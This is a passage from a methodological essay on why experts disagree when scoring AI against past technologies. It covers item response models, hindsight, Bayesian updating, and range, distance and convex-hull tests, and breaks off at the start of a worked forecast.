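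Differences in how coders use the scale can create excess disagreement about AI even when each coder applies the same standards to every technology. For example, coders may agree on what deserves a 1 or a 5 but draw the line between 3 and 4 in different places. They will then give matching scores to technologies near the ends of the scale but different scores to those near that line, so AI will look contested if it is one of them.

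An analyst shouldn't assume that coders are using the scale differently. *Anchoring the Experts* (2014) analyzed a 2010 survey that gave vignettes to experts who rate the ideology of European political parties, and found only limited evidence that experts in different countries used the scale differently.

### An item response model

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, faces a similar problem on a much larger scale. More than 4,200 experts rate countries' political institutions, with about five working independently on each country and year. They score freedom from political killings, for example, from 0 to 4, and one expert may choose "somewhat" where another would choose "mostly" for the same conditions.

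Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, describe how the project separates these differences using an item response model, a type of model that comes from educational testing. Applied to technologies, it works as follows:

1. Each technology has a true level, z, on a continuous scale that nobody observes directly.
2. A coder perceives that level with some random error. The typical size of the error, σ, differs between coders.
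3. Each coder has personal thresholds, τ, that separate one score from the next. The coder gives score k if the perceived level lies between τₖ₋₁ and τₖ.

The probability that a coder gives score k is then

P(k) = F((τₖ − z)/σ) − F((τₖ₋₁ − z)/σ),

where F is usually the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that a normally distributed value falls below a given point.

Suppose AI's true level is 0.75 and two coders both have a σ of 0.5. Coder A gives a 4 to anything between 0.5 and 1.5. Coder B is stricter, giving a 3 to anything between 0 and 1 and a 4 only above that. Coder A then has a 62% chance of giving AI a 4, and Coder B has a 62% chance of giving it a 3. Their most likely scores differ only because their thresholds do. A careless coder with A's thresholds and a σ of 2 would have a 20% chance of giving a 4 and a 13% chance of giving a 1.

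The computer estimates the values of z, σ and τ that best fit the scores. This requires overlap between coders. If an expert rates only one country, a high score could reflect either a good government or a lenient expert. V-Dem therefore asks some experts to rate a second country and has experts rate vignettes, which the model treats as extra cases. The model also assumes at the outset that experts on the same country use similar thresholds, and that countries' average thresholds don't differ greatly.

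The model's starting assumptions can strongly affect its results when few experts' ratings overlap. An earlier version pulled some northern European countries towards the middle of the scale even though their experts had given them perfect scores for decades. Pemstein and colleagues now start from the experts' average ratings and let the model adjust them. They acknowledge that the model still can't detect differences in how experts use the scale where there is little overlap.

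V-Dem's model is designed to give the best estimate of each country's level, so it assigns each expert one error size, σ, for all cases. If the same model were used for technologies, a real dispute about AI would look like ordinary carelessness. An analyst studying disagreement about AI would need to let σ vary by technology as well as by coder, as in the multilevel model described earlier, and check whether AI's σ is still unusually large after the model has allowed for coders' different thresholds.

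A small panel may not have enough scores to estimate each coder's thresholds and error size. A five-level scale has four thresholds, so the analyst would have to estimate five numbers per coder from perhaps twenty scores per attribute. With five coders, recoding the scores by hand using vignettes is probably better.

### Different facts

Coders may understand the question and the scale the same way but disagree about the technology. LEAP's slow-progress scenario described AI that could complete about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person around eight hours, and robots that could load and unload a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard considered this extremely ambitious for the slowest option. One of the report's researchers replied that some respondents thought AI had already reached that level. These people disagree partly about what AI could do in 2025, which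 someone could test.

To check whether coders disagree because they have different information, the analyst asks them to list the facts behind each score, with sources. The analyst combines the lists without names or scores, and the coders read the result and score again in private. If their scores converge, different information probably explains the disagreement. If they don't, each coder can name a finding that would change their score, and the answers may reveal a fact that nobody has established yet.

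A shared file, like the fact sheets described earlier, makes the scores less independent, so the analyst should report both sets of scores and prepare equally thorough files on the past technologies.

### Different expectations of the future

Some coders will let their forecasts influence a score meant to describe the present. Someone who expects AI to replace most office workers may score its current effect on employment higher than the evidence supports. The designer can ask for one score for today and another for 2030, to separate disagreement about the present from disagreement about the future.

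Coders may disagree about the future of AI for different reasons. One may doubt that AI will improve much, while another expects it to improve quickly but have little effect on the economy. In the invented example below, each economist's overall growth forecast is the same in both cases, but what the two economists disagree about changes.

| Source of disagreement | Economist | Chance of rapid AI progress | Growth with rapid progress | Growth otherwise | Overall forecast |
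|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress | A | 10% | 6% | 2% | 2.4% |
| | B | 50% | 6% | 2% | 4.0% |
| Effects of AI | A | 40% | 3% | 2% | 2.4% |
| | B | 40% | 7% | 2% | 4.0% |

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) designed a survey that can distinguish these cases. They wanted to test Cunningham's (2025) claim that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Their respondents included 69 economists, who gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI capabilities by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The economists then forecast economic outcomes overall and under each scenario.

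For several outcomes, they gave the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of their overall forecast and of their forecast for the rapid scenario. The researchers fitted and pooled distributions as in LEAP, but also worked out what each person's answers implied for the slow and moderate scenarios combined. This let them split the total variance into four parts instead of two:

- **Uncertainty about effects:** how unsure each economist is about the outcome within a given scenario.
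- **Disagreement about effects:** how much economists' average forecasts differ within the same scenario.
- **Uncertainty about pace:** how unsure each economist is about which scenario will happen, to the extent that the scenarios lead to different outcomes.
- **Disagreement about pace:** how much economists differ in the probabilities they give the scenarios, again to the extent that the outcomes differ.

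The last part is the variance of the economists' probabilities for rapid progress, multiplied by the squared gap between the average forecasts with and without it. In the invented disagreement about pace, the probabilities of 10% and 50% have a variance of 0.04 and the gap is four points, so this part is 0.04 × 4², or 0.64. If the economists had expected the same growth in every scenario, this part would have been zero, however much they disagreed about AI.

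These are the shares for the economists in the survey:

| Outcome | Uncertainty about effects | Disagreement about effects | Uncertainty about pace | Disagreement about pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 85.2% | 11.6% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
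| Top 10%'s share of wealth, 2030 | 80.1% | 13.8% | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| Top 10%'s share of wealth, 2050 | 79.0% | 19.0% | 1.8% | 0.1% |

Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty. The economists disagree with one another almost entirely about how AI will affect the economy at a given level of capability. For growth in 2030, disagreement about these effects is equivalent to a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, and disagreement about the pace of AI progress is equivalent to less than 0.1.

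The economists did disagree about how fast AI would progress. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a probability of 16.8% or less, and a quarter gave it 60% or more. But this made little difference to their growth forecasts, because the median forecast for 2030 was 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress.

The method probably understates disagreement about pace. It combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement over which of the two is more likely as disagreement about effects. A rough calculation from the published medians and quartiles suggests that correcting this would move about two percentage points of the variance in 2030 growth forecasts from effects to pace. Effects would still account for much more of the variance than pace.

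Karger and colleagues also point out that two people could imagine different levels of capability within the same scenario, and the method would count this as disagreement about effects too. They think the problem is small because respondents' written reasons suggest a broadly shared understanding. Their scenario question also asked people to predict which scenario a panel of experts would choose, so some of the ambiguity in LEAP's question may remain.

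If technology coders are like these economists, telling them exactly what AI can do won't settle their disagreement about its effects. The table should therefore have separate rows for AI's capabilities and its effects. Otherwise, a dispute about economics could look like a dispute about what kind of technology AI is.

### Hindsight

Hindsight is the most serious alternative explanation for excess disagreement about AI. Coders know what happened to electricity and nuclear weapons but not what will happen to AI, and clearer questions and shared evidence can't remove this difference.

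Knowing the outcome can make coders agree about the past. A coder who knows how few states ever acquired nuclear weapons may score the bomb as hard to make without considering how hard it looked at first. Soon after the Second World War, General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb, while several physicists expected it to take about five. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

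Early-date coding tries to make the comparison fairer by having coders score each past technology as it stood in a stated early year, using only what people knew then. Three technologies could be scored like this:

| Technology and date | Suitable documents | Later events that coders must ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy, 1946 | The Acheson–Lilienthal report, an American proposal for international control | The Soviet bomb, commercial nuclear power, the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
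| Genetic engineering, 1975 | The statement issued after the Asilomar Conference | Insulin made by bacteria, genetically modified crops, gene editing |
| The internet, 1995 | Newspaper and magazine articles about the World Wide Web | Smartphones, social media, video streaming |

As with the choice of technologies, the designer needs a rule for choosing documents, such as taking every relevant article from the same few publications. Coders should cite a passage from the documents for each score, and the analyst should send back any score whose explanation mentions a later event.

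The dates should also represent a similar stage of development. The three in the table come one to four years after the first atomic bombs, the first recombinant DNA experiments and the first public websites. By late 2026, AI will be about four years past the release of ChatGPT. But 1995, the date used for the internet, is also 26 years after its earliest network in 1969, so more than one early date is worth trying.

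Different coders should score the different dates. Pemstein and colleagues believe that V-Dem's experts often judge a long stable period as a whole instead of year by year. Their model therefore treats a run of years in which no expert's rating changes as a single observation. A coder who scored the internet for 1993, 1995 and 1997 in one sitting might likewise form one opinion and record it for all three years.

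Suppose scores for the three past technologies have an average variance of 0.3 when coders use everything they know today, and 1.6 when coders score the technologies as of the early dates. If AI's variance is 1.7, its excess disagreement falls from 1.4 to 0.1. The original excess would then seem to come from AI being at an early stage rather than from anything peculiar to AI, though three technologies are too few for a firm conclusion.

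Early-date coding doesn't remove hindsight. A coder reading documents from 1946 still knows that nuclear weapons spread slowly, and may give more weight to the authors who turned out to be right. Coders will therefore probably agree more than people did at the time. If they still disagree more about AI than about the early-date technologies, hindsight could explain part of the remaining gap. If they disagree equally about both, there is stronger evidence that AI is contested because it is at an early stage, unless the old documents were so sparse that coders had to guess.

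Obscure technologies help because fewer coders know how they turned out. The designer can also remove names from the documents, which might disguise a forgotten office machine but not the atomic bomb, and ask coders afterwards whether they recognised the technology. If those who recognised it agree more closely than those who didn't, hindsight is probably still affecting the scores.

### Causes, checks and remedies

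| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different systems or years in mind | Ask coders which system and date they scored, then specify one of each and rescore | Scores converge | Put the system and date at the top of the column |
| Different readings of the question | Ask coders to restate it, or give two halves of the panel different wordings | Restatements differ, or the wording changes the scores | Rewrite the question and rescore every technology |
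| Different uses of the scale | Have everyone score the same anchoring vignettes | Coders give the vignettes different scores but place AI in the same position among them | Recode the scores, or fit an item response model if there are enough of them |
| Different facts | Share the coders' evidence without their scores, then rescore | Scores converge | Give coders equally thorough fact files on every technology |
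| Different expectations of the future | Ask for separate scores for today and a future year, and for forecasts under fixed scenarios | Coders agree about today but not about the future | Separate present attributes from forecasts, and capabilities from effects |
| Hindsight about past technologies | Score past technologies as of an early date, using documents from the time | Disagreement about them rises towards the level for AI | Compare AI with the early-date scores |

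## Does low agreement show that AI lies outside the historical range?

Experts who answer the same clear question from the same evidence may still disagree more about AI than about past technologies, even when the analyst compares early-date scores. One explanation is that AI lies outside the historical range, so experts have nothing comparable to judge it by. Wide disagreement is usually only weak evidence for this. An analyst can learn more about AI's position from the scores themselves than from how much they vary.

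### Three meanings of "outside"

AI could be outside the range of past technologies because it has an extreme score, combines ordinary scores in a new way, or differs in a respect that the table leaves out. Each of these possibilities would affect agreement differently.

If AI is far above every past technology on an attribute, coders have little reason to disagree that it ranks highest. They may disagree about how far it exceeds the old maximum, because the rubric's examples stop there. In the same way, people can agree that a tower is taller than any earlier building without agreeing on its height.

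Coders who infer what they don't know may disagree about a technology that combines attributes in a new way. If past technologies that were easy to copy were also hard for governments to control, a coder who knows that anyone can duplicate a trained model may infer that AI is hard to control too, and give it a 1 for controllability. Another coder may reason from the scarcity of advanced chips and give it a 4. Both coders would give encryption software a low score, because it is easy to copy and needs no scarce equipment.

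A missing attribute is probably the most likely of the three to cause disagreement. Suppose the important difference is that AI can carry out a long task without supervision, and the table has no row for this. One coder might count it under potential for catastrophe, another under ease of control, and a third not at all. Their scores would then differ on two rows meant to measure something else. But if all the coders ignored it, they could agree perfectly even though the table omits this difference.

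### Agreement without precedent, and disagreement within the range

Coders can agree completely on a score that puts AI outside the historical range. In an invented example, five coders score how easy each technology is to copy by counting the powers of ten between the cost of developing it and the cost of copying it. The scale has no upper limit, and a technology that cost $10 million to develop and $100 to copy scores 5. If no past technology scores above 5 and all five coders give AI a 7, AI is outside the range.

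The five-level rubric for ease of copying would hide this result, because AI and encryption software would both fall in its top level. If past technologies have both the lowest and highest possible scores on a scale, coders cannot give AI a more extreme score, even if they believe it is more extreme.

The second case is the table of invented scores for ease of copying, in which the coders gave AI 2, 5, 4, 3 and 5. Four coders used the whole scale from 1 to 5 for past technologies. Coder D used only 2 to 4, but gave AI a 3. Every coder therefore scored AI within their own range for past technologies, although the variance of the scores for AI was 8.5 times that for each past technology.

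Low agreement can be evidence that AI is outside the historical range if low agreement is more common for technologies outside the range than for those inside it. Research on novel ideas offers some support for that condition.

### Johnson and Proudfoot on novel ideas

In *Greater variability in judgements of the value of novel ideas* (2024), business scholars Wayne Johnson and Devon Proudfoot argue that people judge a familiar idea by comparing it with similar ones that they all know. They share few reference points for a novel idea, so they rely more on their own knowledge and tastes, which differ.

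One of their five studies used *Shark Tank*, a television programme in which entrepreneurs pitch to investors. According to the University of Utah's *The fate of novel ideas*, the researchers gathered 1,088 ventures from twelve seasons. Erman reports in *Why New Ideas Are Always Controversial* that an online sample of 1,927 people rated the novelty of the pitches from 1 to 7. Another 1,000 people then judged the value of the 250 most novel and 250 least novel pitches, and their judgements were 7.28% more variable for the novel ones.

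Another study examined 523 audience evaluations of films that premiered at the Sundance Film Festival between 2015 and 2022. Ratings varied more in categories meant for unconventional films, such as NEXT and Midnight, than in conventional ones. This is weaker evidence because the categories differ in other ways. For example, Midnight includes many horror films, and viewers may disagree about those because some people dislike horror.

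The researchers also asked hospitality workers how well 40 sandwiches would sell. The workers disagreed more about the unusual ones. But when the researchers asked some workers to imagine a restaurant specialising in sandwiches that no one had tried before, those workers disagreed more about the conventional ones, even though the sandwiches were the same. Disagreement seems to have depended on whether people had a suitable standard for judging the sandwiches, and an analyst can change that by rewriting the question.

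Johnson tells Swift in an interview, *We already knew there's a bias against creativity*, that the average effect across the studies is 0.63 standard deviations. He explains that about 75% of highly creative ideas would draw more varied judgements than the average uncreative one. The effect is fairly large compared with how much ideas normally differ in the disagreement they draw, but many novel ideas would still draw less than many familiar ones. The extra variation is also small in absolute terms, at least for the *Shark Tank* pitches, where the increase was 7.28%. That is far too small to explain the variance for AI in the invented table.

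Johnson also told Swift that the result was statistically surprising, because people rated novel ideas as less useful on average, and larger numbers usually vary more than smaller ones. That argument is good for quantities such as prices, but not necessarily for ratings. On a scale with a maximum, scores for familiar ideas may vary less simply because their high averages leave them less room to spread.

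Another reason the findings may not carry over to a technology table is that a good rubric tells coders what to count. Whether a sandwich will sell is a broad judgement, and each person can choose what to base it on. A rubric supplies some of the reference points that Johnson and Proudfoot think are missing. In Nautilus' *Why We Reject New Ideas* (2024), Johnson similarly suggests that everyone evaluate a new idea using the same checklist. He also says that disagreement "really tells us something about the evaluators", who may be using different criteria or lack relevant expertise.

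His example of a once-novel idea in that interview is electricity. People now know what it is useful for, but at first they wondered whether it was safe and whether they would use it at all. Every technology in the table was once new, so if newness alone causes disagreement, AI may be no more contested now than electricity was in the 1880s.

### Research proposals, papers and startups

Studies of expert reviewers are more like a technology table than studies of sandwiches are, and their results are mixed. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment with 142 medical researchers and 150 proposals for research on endocrine-related disease. Each researcher scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without knowing who had written them or seeing anyone else's scores.

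Each proposal's novelty score was the share of possible pairs among its standard subject keywords that had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of medical papers. This is close to what a new combination means in a technology table, because the score measures new pairings of ordinary keywords.

The most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel ones, other things being equal, but reviewers disagreed no more about them. Boudreau and colleagues estimated that moving from the lowest to the highest novelty reduced the unexplained variation in scores by 19%, with a standard error of 16 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a 50% decrease to a 12% increase. This rules out a large increase in disagreement, but not one as small as the 7.28% for *Shark Tank* pitches. Reviewers also disagreed a great deal about ordinary proposals. Differences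 between proposals explained only 26% of the variation in scores, so there may have been little agreement for novelty to reduce.

Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, found some evidence that reviewers disagree more about surprising work. They measured surprise by how improbable a paper's abstract was under a language model trained before the paper appeared. Among 8,005 conference papers, the gap between a paper's highest and lowest ratings was significantly wider for the most surprising fifth than for the least surprising fifth on two of the four models. The standard deviation of ratings also rose significantly with surprise on two models, but only one model gave a significant result on both measures. The models ranked papers almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.93, so these uneven results suggest that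 the effect is small.

Gius (2024), in *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success*, suggests that when researchers have no good measure of how unusual part of a startup's strategy is, they could use judges' disagreement about it instead. He bases this on 67 competitions in which judges working alone scored 2,650 startups from 1 to 7. Startups with more distinctive descriptions drew more disagreement.

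His other results show why that could mislead someone studying AI. The judges' scores converged in later rounds, after the startups had revised their applications in response to feedback, so some of the early disagreement came from unclear descriptions. Former founders were also more likely than other judges to disagree with the rest of the panel. An analyst who measured uniqueness by disagreement would count a confusing application, or a panel with several former founders, as a sign of an unusual business.

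Promotion is another possible cause of low agreement. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers*, studied 15,328 papers in *Nature Communications* and their published reviews. Stronger promotional language in a paper's introduction was associated with more disagreement about its novelty if the paper was moderately novel, but the association was negligible for papers with very high or very low novelty. People promote AI heavily, so coders might disagree because some discount the claims more than others, even if AI is only moderately unusual.

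Some people who study research funding want funders to pay attention to disagreement. Jonathan Linton argues that the spread of reviewers' scores can separate risky proposals from mediocre ones. Experienced scientists also seem to see some value in disagreement. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) reports an experiment in which biomedical researchers chose which projects to fund after seeing a set of reviewers' scores for each. They would accept an average score 0.1 points lower in return for an increase of 1 in the variance. But the experimenters assigned the scores themselves, so the result doesn't show whether unusual projects cause disagreement.

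### When experts disagree about political parties

Political scientists have long made a version of the same inference. They ask experts to place parties on scales such as left to right, and some treat a wide spread of placements as a sign that the party's position is vague. Even competent experts answering a clear question may disagree because the party has avoided the issue or its factions contradict one another. Some researchers measure this disagreement with van der Eijk's A, described earlier for single technologies.

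It is reasonable to attribute experts' disagreement about a party to the party itself when the same experts agree closely about other parties on the same scale, because carelessness or a badly written question should have affected those placements too. One statistical approach combines placements on many issues and estimates how much random error each party adds to experts' answers. The equivalent for technologies is to let σ vary by technology.

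Wide disagreement about a party, however, is evidence that its position is vague, not that it is extreme. Experts should easily agree that a party that openly wants to abolish private property is far to the left. They may disagree about a centrist party whose leaders contradict each other. Coders could likewise disagree about AI because it has no single position to score. A free model that people run on their own computers and a service that runs only in a company's data centre may differ greatly in how easy they are to control. AI systems would then vary widely, but each might still fall within the historical range.

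Parties can also be hard to place because their views don't follow the usual pattern. Experts who know a party's view on the environment can often guess its view on immigration, but this doesn't work for a party that combines left-wing and right-wing positions. This supports the idea that a new combination of attributes could cause disagreement. That would happen mainly when coders guess, so asking them for direct evidence on each attribute should reduce the disagreement.

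### How much low agreement should change a forecaster's mind

Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence from low agreement is. Write O for "AI is outside the historical range" and L for "coders agree less about AI than about past technologies". Then

P(O | L) = P(L | O)P(O) / [P(L | O)P(O) + P(L | not O)P(not O)].

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30% probability that AI is outside the range. She thinks low agreement would occur 80% of the time if it is, and 50% of the time if it isn't, because vague questions, hindsight and the other causes described earlier could produce it too. After finding low agreement, her probability should be

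0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.59 = 0.41.

The numbers are illustrative. The rise from 30% to 41% is modest, and AI is still more likely to be inside the range than outside it. The rise comes from the ratio of 0.8 to 0.5. If new technologies nearly always divide experts, so that the second figure is also 0.8, low agreement has no effect on the forecaster's estimate.

The result also depends on what she means by "outside". Suppose her 30% consists of 5% for an extreme score, 10% for a new combination and 15% for a missing attribute. She thinks these would produce low agreement 60%, 75% and 90% of the time, which gives the same weighted average of 80%.

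| Possibility | Probability before | Chance of low agreement | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the range | 70% | 50% | 59% |
| Extreme score | 5% | 60% | 5% |
| New combination | 10% | 75% | 13% |
| Missing attribute | 15% | 90% | 23% |

Low agreement hardly changes the probability of an extreme score. It mainly raises the probability that an attribute is missing, which is also the hardest possibility for an analyst to check using the scores.

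Johnson's figure of 75% gives some idea of a realistic ratio. Suppose, generously, that technologies outside the historical range differ from those inside it as much as novel ideas differ from familiar ones in his studies. Disagreement about AI would then exceed the average for familiar cases 75% of the time if AI is outside the range and 50% of the time if it is inside. Observing above-average disagreement would raise the forecaster's probability that AI is outside from 30% to 39%. More extreme disagreement would be stronger evidence. If only 5% of familiar cases are as contested as AI, about 15.5% of novel ones would be, assuming bell curves with equal spread, and the probability would rise to 57%.

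Low agreement is also more informative once the analyst has removed other causes. Suppose agreement on AI is still unusually low after clearer questions, shared evidence and early-date coding. The forecaster might think this would happen 60% of the time if AI is outside the historical range but only 10% if it is inside. Starting from a prior of 30%, her probability would then be 0.18/(0.18 + 0.07), or 72%. But she can't count the first and later scores as independent evidence, because they come from the same coders and largely repeat the same opinions.

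The forecaster should also update if the coders agree, because if disagreement is evidence that AI is unprecedented, then agreement must be evidence against it. With the original figures, normal agreement would occur 20% of the time if AI is outside the historical range and 50% of the time if it is inside, so finding it would lower her probability that AI is outside from 30% to about 15%.

### Checking each coder's range

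The spread of scores is indirect evidence, since it doesn't show which scores the coders gave. The simplest direct test is to check, for each coder and attribute, whether AI's score is above the highest or below the lowest score the coder gave any past technology.

Average scores can hide coders' judgments that AI lies outside the historical range. Suppose past technologies all score between 3 and 5 on a seven-level scale, and five coders give AI 1, 1, 4, 7 and 7. The average is 4, in the middle of the historical range, but four of the five coders placed AI outside it. Those four agree that AI is unusual but disagree about whether it scores high or low. Comparing each coder's score for AI only with that coder's other scores avoids this problem. It also prevents a high score for AI from being mistaken for an extreme one when the coder tends to give high scores.

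With many attributes, an ordinary technology will often fail a range check by chance. If the table has nineteen past technologies and no tied scores, a new technology of the same kind has a 2 in 20 chance of being the highest or lowest of the twenty on any one attribute. With twelve unrelated attributes, the probability that it is outside the range on at least one of them is

1 − 0.9¹² = 0.72.

A report that AI exceeds the historical range "on at least one attribute" would mean very little, because a past technology could also fall outside the range of the others on at least one. Correlated attributes and tied scores would make this less likely, and the analyst can check how often it happens by testing each past technology against the others. If electricity, the telephone and most of the rest are also outside on one or two attributes, AI is unusual only if it is outside on several more, or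 by a much larger margin.

### Distance to the nearest past technologies

A range check can't detect a new combination of attribute scores, because it tests one attribute at a time. The analyst can instead measure how far AI lies from the past technologies closest to it, using the same Euclidean distance as in the forecast.

Suppose the five coders also score the cost of developing each technology, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). To keep the example simple, they all agree. Nuclear weapons score 5, electricity 4, genetic engineering 3, the printing press 2, encryption 1 and AI 4. On Coder E's scores, AI has a 5 for ease of copying and a 4 for development cost. Its nearest neighbour is genetic engineering, with a 3 on both, so the distance is

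√[(5 − 3)² + (4 − 3)²] = √5 = 2.2.

AI's distance of 2.2 from its nearest past technology is informative only when compared with the distances between past technologies. Encryption, with scores of 5 and 1, is also 2.2 from its nearest past neighbour, the printing press. On Coder E's scores, AI is therefore only as isolated as encryption, the most isolated past technology.

AI has five possible neighbours among the past technologies, while each past technology has only four, which makes AI look slightly less isolated than it should. This bias hardly matters in a longer list. Averaging the distances to the three nearest technologies would make the result depend less on a single neighbour. As with disagreement, AI would have to rank first among at least twenty technologies for its isolation to reach the conventional 0.05 threshold.

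Euclidean distance can miss a new combination of attributes when the attributes are correlated. In these scores, technologies that cost more to develop are generally harder to copy, but AI breaks this pattern. Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to departures from the usual relationship between attributes than to differences that follow it. On Coder E's scores, AI's Mahalanobis distance from the average of the five past technologies is 7.4, which looks very large.

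But the printing press would be an even more extreme outlier than AI if the analyst tested it against the other four past technologies. Those four lie exactly on a straight line, so the Mahalanobis distance treats any departure from the line as infinitely large. This measure is useful only if the table contains many more technologies than attributes.

### The convex hull test

Gary King and Langche Zeng popularised a stricter test among political scientists in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (2006). The test is whether a new case lies in the convex hull of past cases. They wanted to know when data about the past cases could support a prediction about the new one without relying heavily on a model's assumptions.

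With two attributes, the analyst can plot each past technology as a point and imagine stretching a rubber band around all the points. The hull is everything inside the band or on its edge. With any number of attributes, a technology with scores x is in the hull if the analyst can find weights wᵢ such that

x = Σ wᵢxᵢ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ wᵢ = 1,

where xᵢ are the scores of past technology i. On Coder A's scores, for example, electricity has a 2 for copying and a 4 for development cost. That is the average of nuclear weapons (1 and 5) and genetic engineering (3 and 3), so electricity is in the hull of the other past technologies. With more attributes, a computer can search for suitable weights by linear programming.

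If AI is in the hull, some blend of past technologies matches its profile exactly, and a forecaster can interpolate between known cases. If it isn't, the forecaster has to assume that patterns among past technologies also hold outside the hull. AI can fall outside the hull even when each of its attributes is within the historical range, so the test can detect new combinations of attributes.

These are the results for the five coders:

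| Coder | AI's scores (copying, development cost) | Is AI in the hull? | Past technologies outside the hull of the other four | Distance from AI to its nearest neighbour | Largest distance from a past technology to its nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4 | Yes | 3 of 5 | 0 | 2.2 |
| B | 5, 4 | No | 4 of 5 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| C | 4, 4 | No | 4 of 5 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| D | 3, 4 | No | 4 of 5 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
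| E | 5, 4 | No | 3 of 5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

AI falls outside the hull on four of the five coders' scores, but this is not strong evidence that AI is unprecedented, because the same test puts most of the past technologies outside the hull of the others. Nuclear weapons and encryption fall outside on every coder's scores. The distances do not suggest that AI is unusually isolated on any coder's scores, and Coder A gives AI exactly the same profile as electricity.

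The result also depends on which past technologies are on the list. AI looks unusual here because it is expensive to develop and easy to copy, and none of the five past technologies is both. Computer operating systems are both, and if the designer had included them, Coder E might have scored them 5 and 4, which would have put AI in the hull. Before concluding that AI's combination of scores is new, the analyst should therefore look for past technologies that share it. The designer should add any that turn up to the table for every coder to score, along with others chosen by the original rule, so that the additions aren't only cases that make AI look familiar.

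### Why almost everything is outside with many attributes

The hull test quickly becomes useless as the number of attributes grows. With twelve attributes, the hull needs at least thirteen technologies to have any volume, and even then it covers very little of the space.

A theorem that the mathematician J. G. Wendel proved in 1962 shows how severe the problem is. If n technologies have independent profiles drawn from a continuous distribution that is symmetric about its centre, and the table has d attributes, the probability that the centre lies in their hull is

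1 − [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)] / 2ⁿ⁻¹,

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. With nineteen past technologies, the probability is 99.6% for four attributes, 95% for six, 59% for nine and 12% for twelve. The centre is the easiest place for the hull to cover. With twelve attributes, a perfectly average technology would therefore usually be outside the hull, and one with more distinctive scores would almost always be.

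Yes-or-no attributes make the test even stricter. Averaging different yes-or-no profiles always produces a fraction on at least one attribute, so AI can be in the hull only if some past technology has exactly the same profile. One coder gave AI a profile that none of Vermeer's four technologies had, which alone would have put AI outside the hull.

Before testing AI, the analyst should test each past technology against the rest. If seventeen of nineteen are outside the hull of the others, the result for AI is almost uninformative. The analyst can then repeat the test using only the three or four attributes that matter most for the forecast. The analyst should choose these before seeing AI's scores. Otherwise, someone could try different sets of attributes until they got the result they wanted.

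Distance works better with many attributes because it measures how isolated AI is instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. An analyst can say, for example, that AI is further from its nearest neighbour than 15 of 19 past technologies are from theirs. But distances also become less informative as irrelevant attributes are added, because random differences on those attributes make all the technologies look about equally far apart.

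### Looking for a missing attribute

None of these tests can detect an attribute that isn't in the table. If AI and electricity have the same scores on every row, the distance between them is zero, however much they differ in other ways. More coders or more reliable scores wouldn't reveal those differences.

The "cannot be scored" answers may help show whether AI lies outside the historical range. Suppose five coders score each technology on twelve attributes, giving 60 answers per technology. They answer that the question makes no sense nine times for AI and at most twice for any past technology. The rubric evidently fits AI less well. One attribute might be how long a typical unit lasts. A trained model's file doesn't wear out, but its developer may replace it within months, so coders can't tell what to count as its lifespan.

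The analyst should check whether other technologies have the same problem. If coders also struggle to say how long a unit of encryption software lasts, the question was probably written with physical products in mind, and AI isn't an exception. The analyst should treat "I don't know" answers separately, because they suggest that the coder lacks evidence rather than that the technology lacks the attribute.

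Coders' comments can be more specific. After coders finish each column, the designer can ask them what important property of that technology the table leaves out. If four of five coders independently mention that AI can carry out long tasks without supervision, the designer has a good candidate for a new row.

Coders should also say what the table leaves out about past technologies, since any short table will omit something important about most of them. For nuclear weapons, coders might point out that states have used them mainly as a threat since 1945. A long list of omissions for AI is little evidence that it lies outside the historical range if the lists for nuclear weapons and the internet are just as long.

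Once the designer has defined the new attribute, coders can score every technology on it. A thermostat, an aircraft's autopilot and a computer virus, for example, might all score above the minimum for working without supervision. If AI scores well above them, the range check can detect that extreme score, which it couldn't do while the attribute was missing. Otherwise, AI may have seemed unprecedented only because the table contained no technology that worked on its own.

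It can also help to compare the scores with the coders' direct judgements of similarity. Coders might say that AI is quite unlike any past technology, even though their own scores put it close to electricity. This wouldn't prove that an important attribute was missing, since Slovic and colleagues described a similar mismatch for hazards. But the analyst can ask the coders what makes AI and electricity different and check whether the table has a row for it.

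Analysts can also check the table against the outcomes of past technologies. If two technologies have nearly identical scores but one spread quickly and the other failed, the table may lack an attribute that affects adoption. Chance could also explain a single pair, so the analyst should look for several such pairs that differ in the same way. This check can only reveal attributes that mattered in the past. If an attribute first became important with AI and no coder mentions it, neither the scores nor the comments will reveal it.

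## Using contested scores in a forecast

If experts still disagree about AI's score after the designer has clarified the questions and shared the evidence, the forecaster has to decide what score to enter. The average, though the obvious choice, hides how much the forecast depends on which expert the forecaster asked.

### A worked forecast

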